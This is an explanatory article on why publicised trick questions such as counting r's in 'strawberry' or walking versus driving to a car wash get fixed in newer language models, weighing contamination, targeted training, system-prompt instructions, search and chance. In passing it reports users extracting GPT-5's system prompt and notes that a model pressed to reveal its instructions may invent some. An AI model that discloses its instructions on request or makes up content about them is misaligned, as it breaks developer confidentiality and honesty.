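# Why public trick questions get fixed in later AI models, and whether the fix is generalisation or memorisation

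## What it means for a trick question to be fixed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes get short questions wrong that most people find easy. In 2024 the famous example was "How many r's are in strawberry?", which many models got wrong. Newer models usually give the right answer, three. In February 2026 another question spread across social media. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

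Some newer models now recommend driving, and people disagree about what such a change means. The newer models may reason better, or the publicity may have put the answer into them. Both examples are trick questions in that most people can answer them, but a model gets them wrong because a familiar pattern or a salient detail, such as the short distance, misleads it. A trick question is fixed when a later model or product version reliably answers it correctly after earlier ones got it wrong. This definition doesn't specify the cause, for which there are at least six candidates.

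### How a model arrives at an answer

In pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next piece of text from what precedes it. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and then use rewards, which means that a person or a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. The training data may also include user feedback and bug reports. A trick question that one model answered wrongly can therefore reach its successor through web text, a user's complaint, or both.

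A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For one of its models, the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025, but the training data run to January 2026. Anyone who mistook the first date for the training cutoff would wrongly rule out five months of web discussion as possible training data.

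Text reaches the model as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, each replaced by a number. According to the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes on the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. These numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain, so to count letters, the model must have learned the spelling of its tokens elsewhere in training.

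Three more things affect the answer after training has ended. Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before answering, such as spelling out a word letter by letter before counting. Developers can also place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. Finally, answers vary by chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same model can recommend driving one time and walking the next.

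### Six routes to a fix

Critics usually suspect that the model learned the answer from the web. Once a question is famous, people post it along with the wrong answer, the right answer and explanations of both, and a model trained on those pages can learn to associate the question with the right answer. This is called contamination, which means that the training data contains a test question, its answer or discussion of it. It has happened with less famous material. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an overview of the problem, reports that GPT-4 easily solved programming-contest problems from before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones.

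Developers filter their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after exact copies of a question are deleted, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussion can remain and still point towards the answer. The connection can be even less direct. In an example from *DCR* (2025), a test contains the sentence that Donald Trump is the 47th US president, and the training data contain the sentence that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. A viral trick question probably leaves mostly indirect traces like these, in jokes and explainers. However, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the date for Claude Fable 5's training data, a month before the car wash post. If that date covers every stage of training, reactions to the post cannot explain how Fable 5 answers.

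A developer can also train on the question deliberately. The crude way is to add that one question and its answer to the training data. A better way is to write a short program that picks thousands of words, asks for the count of some letter in each, and computes the correct answers for use as rewards. Whether the result counts as generalisation depends on whether the test questions must be new to the developer as well as to the model. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes "system-centric generalization", which is success in situations the system itself has not met, from "developer-aware generalization", which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. A model trained on the generated questions may count letters correctly in words it never practised on, which is generalisation in the system-centric sense. This does not show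 that it can answer questions its developer did not foresee. Some of the disagreement over patched questions arises because people use "generalisation" in different senses.

Adding a warning to the system prompt takes less effort than any training. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps, and the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 includes an instruction to number each letter before giving a count. Another instruction is to quote every premise of a classic puzzle, to check that it is not a new variant. Such wording can greatly change a model's answers. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put a 100-metre version of the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six conditions. The model never recommended driving when it had no system prompt, but did in 85% of trials when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn.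 Adding details about the user, such as the car model and where the car was parked, raised the figure to 95%, and the full prompt, which combined every layer Jo tested, raised it to 100%.

The gain depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model was correct in 100% of 100 answers when given the same four-part instruction alone, but in only 0% and 30% when the instruction was inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products. A prompt fix also leaves the model itself unchanged. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to the apps' prompts do not apply to the API, which programmers use to access the model directly, so the model would still fail there on a question fixed only by such an update.

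Some products answer with outside help. Running a line of code counts letters perfectly and avoids the problem of tokens, though users in 2024 had to know to ask for it. Web search can, less admirably, find publicity about the question. Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, hosts polls in which models vote on a question and give reasons. In one poll, Sonar Pro, a search-backed model, recommended taking the car and mentioned the "AI car wash test". In another, its answer included the share of humans who had chosen driving in an earlier test.

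Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this effect on medical exam questions, using systems that search the web over many steps before answering. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from one test. Contamination inflated scores on whole tests by up to 4%. The effect could be much larger for a single viral question, since a search for its wording is likely to return articles about it. A model that can search the web can find these articles even if its training ended before the question appeared.

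A model may also start answering a trick question correctly because it has improved in general, without developers targeting that question. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues trained models on 19 artificial tasks about the characters inside tokens and found that the ability to solve them appears suddenly and only late in training. This may not hold for commercial models, but if it does, longer training could fix a question about the letters in a word even if the model never trained on that question.

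Finally, the model may not have improved at all. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. GLM-4.7 failed the single trial and then got six of ten right. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single trial and then failed all ten. GPT-5 got seven of ten right. If a model has a 70% success rate, a person who asks it once has a 30% chance of seeing a failure, which they might post online. If the next version has the same success rate, a reader who tries it once has a 70% chance of getting a correct answer and thinking the question has been fixed. Since people share failures more eagerly than successes, many famous trick questions probably drew attention because a model happened to fail the first time someone asked.

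### From one recalled answer to a broad ability

The routes describe where a fix came from, which is a separate matter from what the model learned. A model has memorised if it answers from a stored association with the question's wording, so that its answer stays the same even when the question changes in a way that matters. It has generalised if it answers by a procedure that also works on questions of the same kind that were not in its training data. There are many possibilities between the two, so the terms work poorly as an either-or choice.

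A model that now answers a trick question correctly may have learned anything from that one answer to a broad ability, and different test questions can distinguish these cases. In the narrowest case, the model links "strawberry" and "r" with "three", which doesn't help it with "blueberry". A slightly more general model has learned a solution template, for instance that questions about walking or driving to a place that services cars call for "drive". A narrow skill covers one family of questions properly, such as counting any letter in any word, or checking whether the thing to be serviced has to make the trip. A broad ability would be a habit of noticing unstated requirements wherever they occur.

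| What the model has acquired | Original question | Paraphrase | Variant with a different answer | Unrelated new trick question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled answer | Right | Right if the wording stays close, otherwise unreliable | Wrong: the old answer comes back | No better than older models |
| A solution template | Right | Right | Right if the change fits the template, wrong if it removes a fact the template assumes | No better than older models |
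| A narrow skill | Right | Right | Right | No better than older models |
| A broad ability | Right | Right | Right | Better than older models, with some failures |

The test in the paraphrase column is the weakest. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that a model relying on familiar wording should lose accuracy when the wording changes but the required knowledge does not. A drop is much more informative than no drop, because a model that has memorised a template can still use it after the question is reworded. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, eleven models scored almost the same on 275 paraphrased problems as on the originals. The paper concludes that this test limits how much of their accuracy could come from memorised wording, but not how much could come from memorised methods.

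Variants that change the correct answer are better at exposing a memorised template, provided they alter more than surface details. A model relying on a template for walk-or-drive questions can still answer correctly when a petrol station replaces the car wash. It fails on the variant that Li and colleagues suggest, in which the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can walk. Answering "drive" there is over-activation, which means giving the answer that a hidden constraint would require when the constraint does not apply. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found that performance on familiar elementary problems with small alterations dropped by more than 45% on average, even when the prompt told models to take the wording as correct.

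The last column sets the strictest standard, and it requires a comparison with an older model, since no plausible ability makes a model immune to every trick. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 new questions in which an unstated fact defeats the plan, and the best of twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Gains can also fall just short of this standard. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses the term "shallow generalization" for improvement that spreads from leaked test items to unleaked items of the same test, but not to related tests.

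Real models tend to fit more than one row. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took school maths problems that models had solved without writing any steps, where recall is most suspected, and changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer hold. Working in English, the largest model they tested still gave the old answer on 32% of the edited problems without written steps and on 20% with them. On paraphrases of the original problems, it was right 81% of the time without steps and 99% with them. About a tenth of the edited problems kept their old answer, so the 32% somewhat overstates the recall. Even so, this model was partly recalling and partly calculating on this set of problems, and writing out its reasoning moved it towards calculation.

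*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) similarly found that chess play worsened gradually as positions moved away from well-documented ones. Without a reasoning mode, play fell to random moves where there were few precedents. Generalisation and memorisation may even share internal parts of a model. In models that had memorised wrong training answers, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts doing the general calculation appeared to be a subset of those producing the memorised answer.

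### Why the original question cannot decide

Every row of the table has the same entry in its first column, so that column cannot help distinguish between the explanations. An observation changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If a leaked answer and better reasoning would each make "drive" 95% likely, the ratio is one and the odds do not change, so repeating the famous question or asking it of more models does not help.

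Other checks can rule out some of the routes. Running the question repeatedly shows whether a correct answer was chance. Using the API with no system prompt, search or code execution removes the product's help, and a training cutoff before the question was first posted rules out learning from web discussion of it. Deliberate training and general improvement usually remain possible, as does leakage if the model is recent enough, and someone has to change the question to tell these apart.

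Even a clean result on changed questions is better evidence of which row of the table a model fits than of how it got there. Deliberate training can produce a single answer, a template or a real skill, depending on what the developer put in. Leaked discussion can also take a model beyond the top row. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that models can generalise from facts they first learned by rote, so a web page explaining why the car has to be there might teach a model more than the word "drive". The companies have the information needed to tell how a model was fixed. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that, for published test scores, whether a model picked up a test's content depends on the particular training run, and the party publishing the score is the one in a position to disclose it.

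## Early disputes over patched answers, and what developers have disclosed

Disputes over patched answers began before ChatGPT, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. These earlier OpenAI models continued whatever text the user typed rather than answering questions as a chatbot does, so critics tested them by writing the opening of a short story and checking whether the continuation made sense.

### The prompts that GPT-3 failed

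In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a list of prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. GPT-3 appeared within months, and Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote new prompts for it. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports the results of 157 tests, which Douglas Summers-Stay ran for them because OpenAI had refused them access. By their count, GPT-3 succeeded in 71 tests, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16.

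The two published some of the failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article arguing that GPT-3 writes fluently but has a poor grasp of the world. One prompt describes a thirsty person with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway to the living room, and GPT-3's solution was to take off the door and saw it in half.

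Marcus and Davis openly made these prompts difficult. They tested candidates on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded the ones it continued sensibly. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but when prompts are chosen because a model failed them, the model tends to do better on a rerun by chance alone.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and published the answers in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The newer version correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on prompts from the magazine article. In its answers there were now three trophies, the legs came off the dining table, and the person with the cold took a sip to see whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice. Alexander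 inferred that such failures disappear within a year or two as models get bigger, so a list of them is weak evidence about what these models can never do. But he said Marcus might still be right that they lack some part of human intelligence.

Alexander had considered whether OpenAI patched the published prompts. He also tried a similar example for each one, and reported that OpenAI had not put Marcus's examples in by hand. He did not print the extra examples, so readers can't judge how different they were. Success on close copies would be evidence that the model wasn't just recalling a single answer, but it could still have been using a solution template.

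Some of the supposed errors were also debatable. The newer model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which is a mistake if the prompt is a test of geography. Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a sensible guess at what a real speaker would say. When he reworded the prompt to be about the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model gave English. If he is right, the model could already associate Trenton with English, and a successor could give the expected answer to the original prompt just by getting better at identifying it as a test.

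Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running the whole set, now 80 prompts, on the newer version. Under strict marking, it produced 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, which raised the success rate from 45% to 50%. With so few prompts, a five-point difference could easily be chance. They agreed that the answers were much less bizarre and the errors subtler. But the newer version also failed some prompts that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. For example, when six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven, but the newer version answered five. They objected that Alexander could not have found such cases because he had retested only failures.

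A rough calculation shows why the objection matters. If every prompt had a 45% chance of success on each run, six prompts that had failed once would produce 2.7 successes on average when rerun on the same model, and at least four successes about a quarter of the time. The real effect was probably smaller, since some prompts are harder than others and a model will fail the hard ones repeatedly.

The rerun also provides a check on patching, though Davis and Marcus did not use it for this. The six magazine prompts that Alexander had tried all failed in 2020. In the rerun, three succeeded, one produced a flawed answer and two failed, so their success rate was 50%, the same as for the whole set. If OpenAI had corrected the best-known prompts specifically, their success rate should have been higher than that. But six prompts are too few to rule out a patch on one or two of them.

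In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, in a passage later quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus conceded to Alexander that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. In a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that Alexander had wrongly attributed to him the claim that GPT's failures "prove" purely statistical AI to be a dead end.

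Alexander and Marcus disagreed mainly about the steady supply of new prompts that models failed, and much less about the old ones. Alexander thought critics had to keep finding slightly less trivial tasks because each new model cleared the previous list. Marcus thought the continuing failures had a common cause that better scores on known examples did not remove. Settling the question requires testing both the old and the new model on new prompts, rather than rerunning the old ones.

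Marcus referred to the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with the help of human labellers. An improvement over the original GPT-3 could therefore also have come from the labellers' work, as another critic had already suspected, rather than from greater size.

### Whether contractors wrote the answers

In March 2022, in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion*, the economist Gary Smith accused OpenAI of patching GPT-3's answers. That January he had reported asking GPT-3 "Is it safe to walk downstairs backwards if I close my eyes?" four times. The replies were contradictory, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. On 18 March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. In the meantime he had read in OpenAI's description of GPT-3 that about 40 contractors labelled data for the company. He concluded that either GPT-3 had been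 trained on his questions or, more likely, the contractors had written good answers to them.

Smith then tried to detect the labellers' corrections by making up new questions on 18 March and repeating them the next day. One was whether it is easier to catch a banana or an angry cat. GPT-3's first answer was the banana, because bananas are smaller than cats. The next day, its explanation was that an angry cat is much more agile. Smith reported that seven new questions got poor or evasive answers on the first day and good answers on the second. He inferred that GPT-3 flagged uncertain answers to the labellers, who corrected them overnight.

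OpenAI did use contractors, but to produce training data. For InstructGPT, they wrote examples of good answers, which OpenAI trained the model to imitate. They also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used its predictions as rewards in training the first. This training happens before users see the model and does not require anyone to edit individual replies. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken.

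Still, the labelling is a documented example of deliberate post-training, which is one way to fix a model's answers. It targeted instruction-following, a very broad class of behaviour. If OpenAI had replaced the model behind GPT-3 between January and March, that training would be enough to explain why Smith's January questions went better in March. A weaker version of his charge could also be true, that the prompts the contractors worked on included some publicised question. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that without the dataset.

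Chance certainly played a part in the overnight changes. Someone who repeated another of Smith's questions, on whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, got both good and bad answers within a few tries. But if GPT-3 had answered sensibly half the time, the chance that seven questions that failed one day would all succeed the next would be 1 in 128. At a 90% success rate, the chance rises to 48%, but Smith should then have struggled to find seven failures, and he wrote that he found such questions easily. Unless he left out questions that GPT-3 still answered badly, an unannounced update or a change of settings seems more likely than chance alone, and neither would have required anyone to write an answer to the banana question.

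Smith's best idea was to change a question after its answer had been fixed. Once GPT-3's answer to the campfire question was the match, he asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, and the response was that there was no definitive answer. He took this as confirmation that a labeller had corrected only the answer to the original wording. The reasoning is sound in principle, but this variant is a poor test because a cardboard box will at least burn. He also reported only one answer to it.

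Later reruns by other people provide some evidence against stored answers. Smith had also retried the dining table prompt, and GPT-3 suggested serving dinner in the dining room. In Alexander's run the table's legs were removed, and in Davis and Marcus's run the table went through sideways. A model that had learned one approved answer would be expected to repeat it. Smith had treated identical answers as a sign of human editing, but a model that strongly favours one continuation will also produce them without any editing. Davis and Marcus noticed that their run and Alexander's gave almost the same first 15 words about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court. Both continuations then half-excused the bathing suit, which a labeller correcting the prompt is unlikely to have written.

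### Instructions to count and to quote the puzzle

Outsiders could only guess at what OpenAI had done in 2022, but they have since been able to read some of another developer's corrections directly. Simon Willison reported in August 2024, in *Anthropic Release Notes*, that Anthropic had begun publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps, starting with versions dated 12 July. Anthropic has kept several later versions online with their dates, so readers can see when an instruction about trick questions was added and when it was removed.

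The July prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only a general instruction to think step by step about maths, logic and other problems that benefit from it. By 22 October 2024 Anthropic had added two specific instructions. In the first, Anthropic stated that Claude can count words, letters and characters accurately only if it writes a number tag after each item, and told it to do so when there were few items. For a long text, Claude was to warn the user that it could only approximate. Tagging helps because the model has to write out each letter it counts instead of relying on tokens, which hide the spelling, and the last tag is the answer.

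In the other addition, Anthropic told Claude to respond to familiar puzzles by writing out the constraints stated in the message and supporting each with a quotation. Anthropic explained in the prompt that Claude "can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". This is an unusually direct admission by a developer that its model tends to answer the version of a puzzle it knows rather than the one it was given, which is the behaviour that defines memorisation.

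Both instructions address a class of questions and don't mention "strawberry" or any particular riddle, although famous examples like these may well have prompted them. The publisher O'Reilly describes the counting instruction in a later Claude prompt as a hedge against being asked how many r's are in "raspberry". This is a plausible outside reading, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. By that logic, an instruction is good evidence that the model used to fail, but much weaker evidence that it has stopped failing.

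Anthropic does not report how much either instruction helped. The October prompt came with a new version of Sonnet 3.5, so comparing the app before and after would not separate the prompt's effect from the model's. The instructions may also have had no effect, because Anthropic's prompts are long and Jo's follow-up found that a long prompt can undo a useful instruction.

The prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, kept both instructions in firmer wording and dropped the admissions of weakness. The prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 contain nothing about counting letters or quoting puzzles. A plausible explanation is that developers use a prompt to correct a model that is already in use, then train the behaviour into the next model and delete the instruction. If so, one kind of fix replaced another, and the trained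 fix would also apply through the API.

The deletion alone cannot establish this. Anthropic may have removed the instructions because it found that the new models counted well enough without special training, that few users cared, or that the instructions did more harm than good by making answers longer. Separating these explanations would require asking Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 the same letter-counting questions through the API, with no system prompt, and even that would not reveal what Anthropic had trained them on.

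### A leaked warning about riddles

OpenAI's system prompt for GPT-5 contains a similar instruction, if a leak is genuine. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (August 2025) reported users' claims that they had extracted the prompt, including banned wording and style rules. One copy of a purported GPT-5 prompt posted online tells the model to pay close, sceptical attention to the exact wording of riddles, trick questions and tests of bias, and to assume that it differs subtly from versions the model has seen before.

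This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's own publications because the text reached the public through users, and a model pressed to reveal its instructions can make some of them up. If the passage is real, it is a correction through the prompt, like the Claude instructions, but it targets an even wider class of questions. Anthropic told Claude to check whether a puzzle was a variant, whereas this passage tells the model to assume that it is one. That assumption is false whenever a user asks a classic riddle in its original form, so a model that followed the instruction too readily might look for a twist that isn't there and get an easy question wrong.

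### What the documents leave out

For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is turned on. A person who tries a viral question in the app may therefore be testing the model under unpublished instructions.

Using the API does not always remove this problem. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model correctly answered 15 August 2025, which it could not have learned in training. When he supplied his own system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had evidently not replaced the hidden text that contained the date. Nothing in this test suggests that the hidden text mentioned riddles, but a tester who leaves the system prompt empty cannot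 assume that the model received no instructions.

Developers disclose far less about training. Anthropic says its training data may include user feedback and bug reports, which is the closest its documents come to describing how a complaint could lead to a fix. For years, it has also used system prompts to tell Claude to point dissatisfied users to a "thumbs down" button that sends feedback to the company. Complaints could therefore reach training, but Anthropic does not say which ones, if any, it trained on, or whether it turned any into practice questions on a whole class of problems.

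The lack of any such statement is weak evidence of whether a developer trained on a given question. Sceptics who suspect a company of hiding a patch read too much into it, as do admirers who think the company would have mentioned one. Developers have little reason to announce each small set of examples they add, so they would probably say nothing whether or not they had trained on the question. If, for example, a developer would disclose such training one time in twenty, its silence would lower the odds that it had trained on the question by only 5%.

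## Counting letters: from strawberry to blueberry and cranberry

Developers disclose little about training, so most evidence on how a question got fixed comes from the models' answers. Letter counting is a good case because people have been publishing models' attempts for more than two years. New questions of the same kind are also easy to invent, and a simple program can mark the answers.

### Why tokens make counting hard

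A model that answers immediately has to get from tokens to a number without writing out any steps. If "strawberry" is split into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", the model must retrieve the number of r's in each (one, none and two), add them up and output "three" as its next token. It must do all this in one pass through its layers, the fixed series of calculations that produces each token. A person who hears the question also receives a word rather than letters, but can spell it under their breath before answering.

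The model also has many spellings to learn, because capital letters, spaces and punctuation can change which tokens a word becomes. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists some variants of "strawberry", such as the word in capitals or after a bracket, and finds that GPT-4 uses 22 different tokens for them. "Apple" appears 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary. People rarely spell out common words, so the model gets little direct help with these spellings from its training text.

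Spelling the word out first, as Anthropic's counting instruction required, makes the task much easier because each letter is then a separate token. At each step the model only has to recognise one letter and, if it is an r, add one to the total it has written so far.

The model may still misspell the word, lose track of the total, or state an answer first and then spell the word to justify it. Users have seen models make all of these mistakes.

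### Are tokens really to blame?

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the popular explanations by asking nine models how many times a given letter occurs in each of 500 random English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. The letter always came from the word itself, and most letters in a word occur only once, so a program that always answered "one" might have beaten most of these models.

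Xu and Ma tested the token explanation by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and by forcing the software to pass the word to the model as single-letter tokens. If the models failed only because tokens hide the letters, accuracy should have risen sharply. It stayed about the same or fell, so they concluded that tokens are not the cause.

They also rejected the explanation that models have too little experience with separate letters, because the models could still tell whether a film review was positive when it was split into separate letters, with only a small loss of accuracy. They rejected the idea that words with many different letters overload the model, because accuracy did not depend on the number of different letters, although it did fall as words grew beyond about ten letters.

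A well-known failure of GPT-5 seems to support them. Soon after the model's release in August 2025, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a conversation in which it kept giving three as the number of b's in "blueberry". The data scientist Max Woolf pointed out that the answer was still three when the user wrote the word in other ways, including some that gave each letter its own token. He thought this made tokens a less convincing excuse. However, the user was disputing GPT-5's answers in that conversation. If the earlier wrong answers were part of the text the model was continuing, they may have made another "three" more likely.

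These results refute the simple claim that a model would count correctly if it received the letters. They don't show that tokens are harmless, because all the models Xu and Ma tested had learned from ordinary tokens and may not have learned to use single letters given to them after training.

Rabe and colleagues made the change before training instead. They trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but for one of them they added information about each token's spelling to the numbers that represent the token. That model counted letters correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the other. Since the models were otherwise alike, the lack of spelling information must have caused some of the errors. But the model with this information still failed almost three-quarters of the time, so there was also another cause.

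Newer models also show signs of the effect. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on how many letters various words contain. This differs slightly from counting one letter, but tokens should make it hard for the same reason. Without a reasoning mode, the models were right for 97.7% of single-token English words but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which could explain part of the drop.

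Their comparison with random strings of letters deals with that problem, since the strings had the same lengths as the English words. The strings were easier, even though models have never seen most of them, probably because the software splits them into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. The errors on English words came mostly from tokens that contain several letters. For example, Gemma 4 received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted eleven letters instead of ten. The high score on single-token words suggests that models have memorised the lengths of common words.

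In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for letter counts inside small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had to give the number of times a letter occurs in a word as their next token, and most did little better than guessing between one, two and three. But a simple classifier trained to read the count from a model's internal numbers was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words it had not been trained on. In the two models the researchers traced in most detail, the last layers made the correct answer less likely. One of these, a Qwen model, answered "one" almost every time.

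This shows that the models had much of the information they needed, but it doesn't prove that they had finished counting, because the classifier may have added up information that the models never added up themselves. The usual explanation is about half right. Tokens force models to learn spellings indirectly, but models have learned many spellings and often fail to use them when they have to answer at once.

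### From two r's to written reasoning

*AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (August 2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several of the conversations that had made the question famous. In one, a user spelled out the word for ChatGPT, counting three r's. ChatGPT replied that the user had cleverly split up the word to make it seem as if there were three, but there were still just two. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot would accept the correct number after some persuasion, then give the wrong one when he asked again in the same conversation.

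Some of the blog's readers defended "two" as the natural answer, because someone who asks about the r's in "strawberry" probably wants to know whether "berry" has one r or two. Nobody forgets the r in "straw". People's answers to such questions in the training text would then be about the end of the word. This argument, which resembles Alexander's defence of "Spanish" as the language of someone from Trenton, may explain why "two" was such a common answer. It can't explain all the errors, because another reader later asked ChatGPT about "frsjfrljdflsijfrlfrrr", a meaningless string that nobody would need help spelling, and it counted seven r's instead of six.

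By December ChatGPT was getting "strawberry" right at least some of the time. In the comments on Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), one reader reported that it answered correctly when asked how many instances of the letter R there are in the word, but still said two when asked "How many Rs are in strawberry?" Another reader got "two" for "cranberry", which has three. One would expect memorised answers to depend on the wording, but with so few tries the difference could also have been chance.

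Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the post, found that ChatGPT could now count various letters in single words, so he doubted that OpenAI had fixed only "strawberry". But it made mistakes with longer text. He asked for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, and ChatGPT counted them word by word. It got 10 of the 71 words wrong and gave a total of 56 instead of 50. When he asked again, it wrote a short program and got the right answer.

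In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The press had previously known the project by its code name, Strawberry. A Language Log reader tried the question on o1 and was satisfied with the answer, but a single success on a famous question could have many causes.

Xu and Ma provide better evidence that written reasoning can fix the problem. When they told GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy on their random words rose from 82.4% to nearly 100%. The model had not changed, and it can hardly have memorised discussions of 500 random words. It could already count letters but often didn't unless told to reason. A model that always reasons first, as o1 does, should therefore get "strawberry" right even without being trained on the question, though OpenAI may have trained o1 on it as well.

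Training on the task itself was less effective. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on examples of letter counting, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at giving the length of a word fell from 74.6% to 64.4%, and its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The skill it learned was so narrow that it did not extend even to other questions about the letters in a word.

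### One r too many, and the b's in blueberry

People began to change the question once models could answer the original. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, users tested models on a misspelling with four r's. Four Gemini 2.0 models and GPT-4o answered three. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini listed the letters and correctly answered four.

One of the Gemini models failed even though it had a reasoning mode. It spelled the word out in its answer as "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", without the extra r. It had recalled the usual spelling instead of the one in the question, and counted the r's in that. Another user reported that a model answered correctly for a version with five r's and for one with only two, so the failure may depend on how close the misspelling is to the familiar word.

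Someone replying on Google's behalf later told the users that a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro "includes improvements that should resolve the issue". Developers rarely connect a new model this directly to a public complaint about a trick question. The reply doesn't make clear whether Google had worked on letter counting or just expected a better model to make fewer mistakes.

Woolf ran a much larger test in August 2025. He asked ten models how many r's are in "strawberry", 100 times each, through an API and with no instructions of his own. Every model was right every time except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes answered two or four. He suspected that the developers had added the question to the models' training data. He then asked each model 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry".

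Most models again got a perfect score, including some that did not use a reasoning mode. If a model makes no errors in 274 tries, its true error rate on that question is very likely below about 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b made some mistakes. GPT-5 Chat, the version of GPT-5 made for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, was the main exception. It often answered three, and once, when trying to point out the third b, it wrote "blueberrby". Some of its correct answers began with "three" and changed to "two" when it checked the letters.

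ChatGPT normally uses a router, which sends each question to either a reasoning model or a faster one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken around the launch and that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". This may explain some of the failures that users posted, but it can't explain Woolf's results, because he sent his questions directly to GPT-5 Chat and got similar errors through OpenAI's own API.

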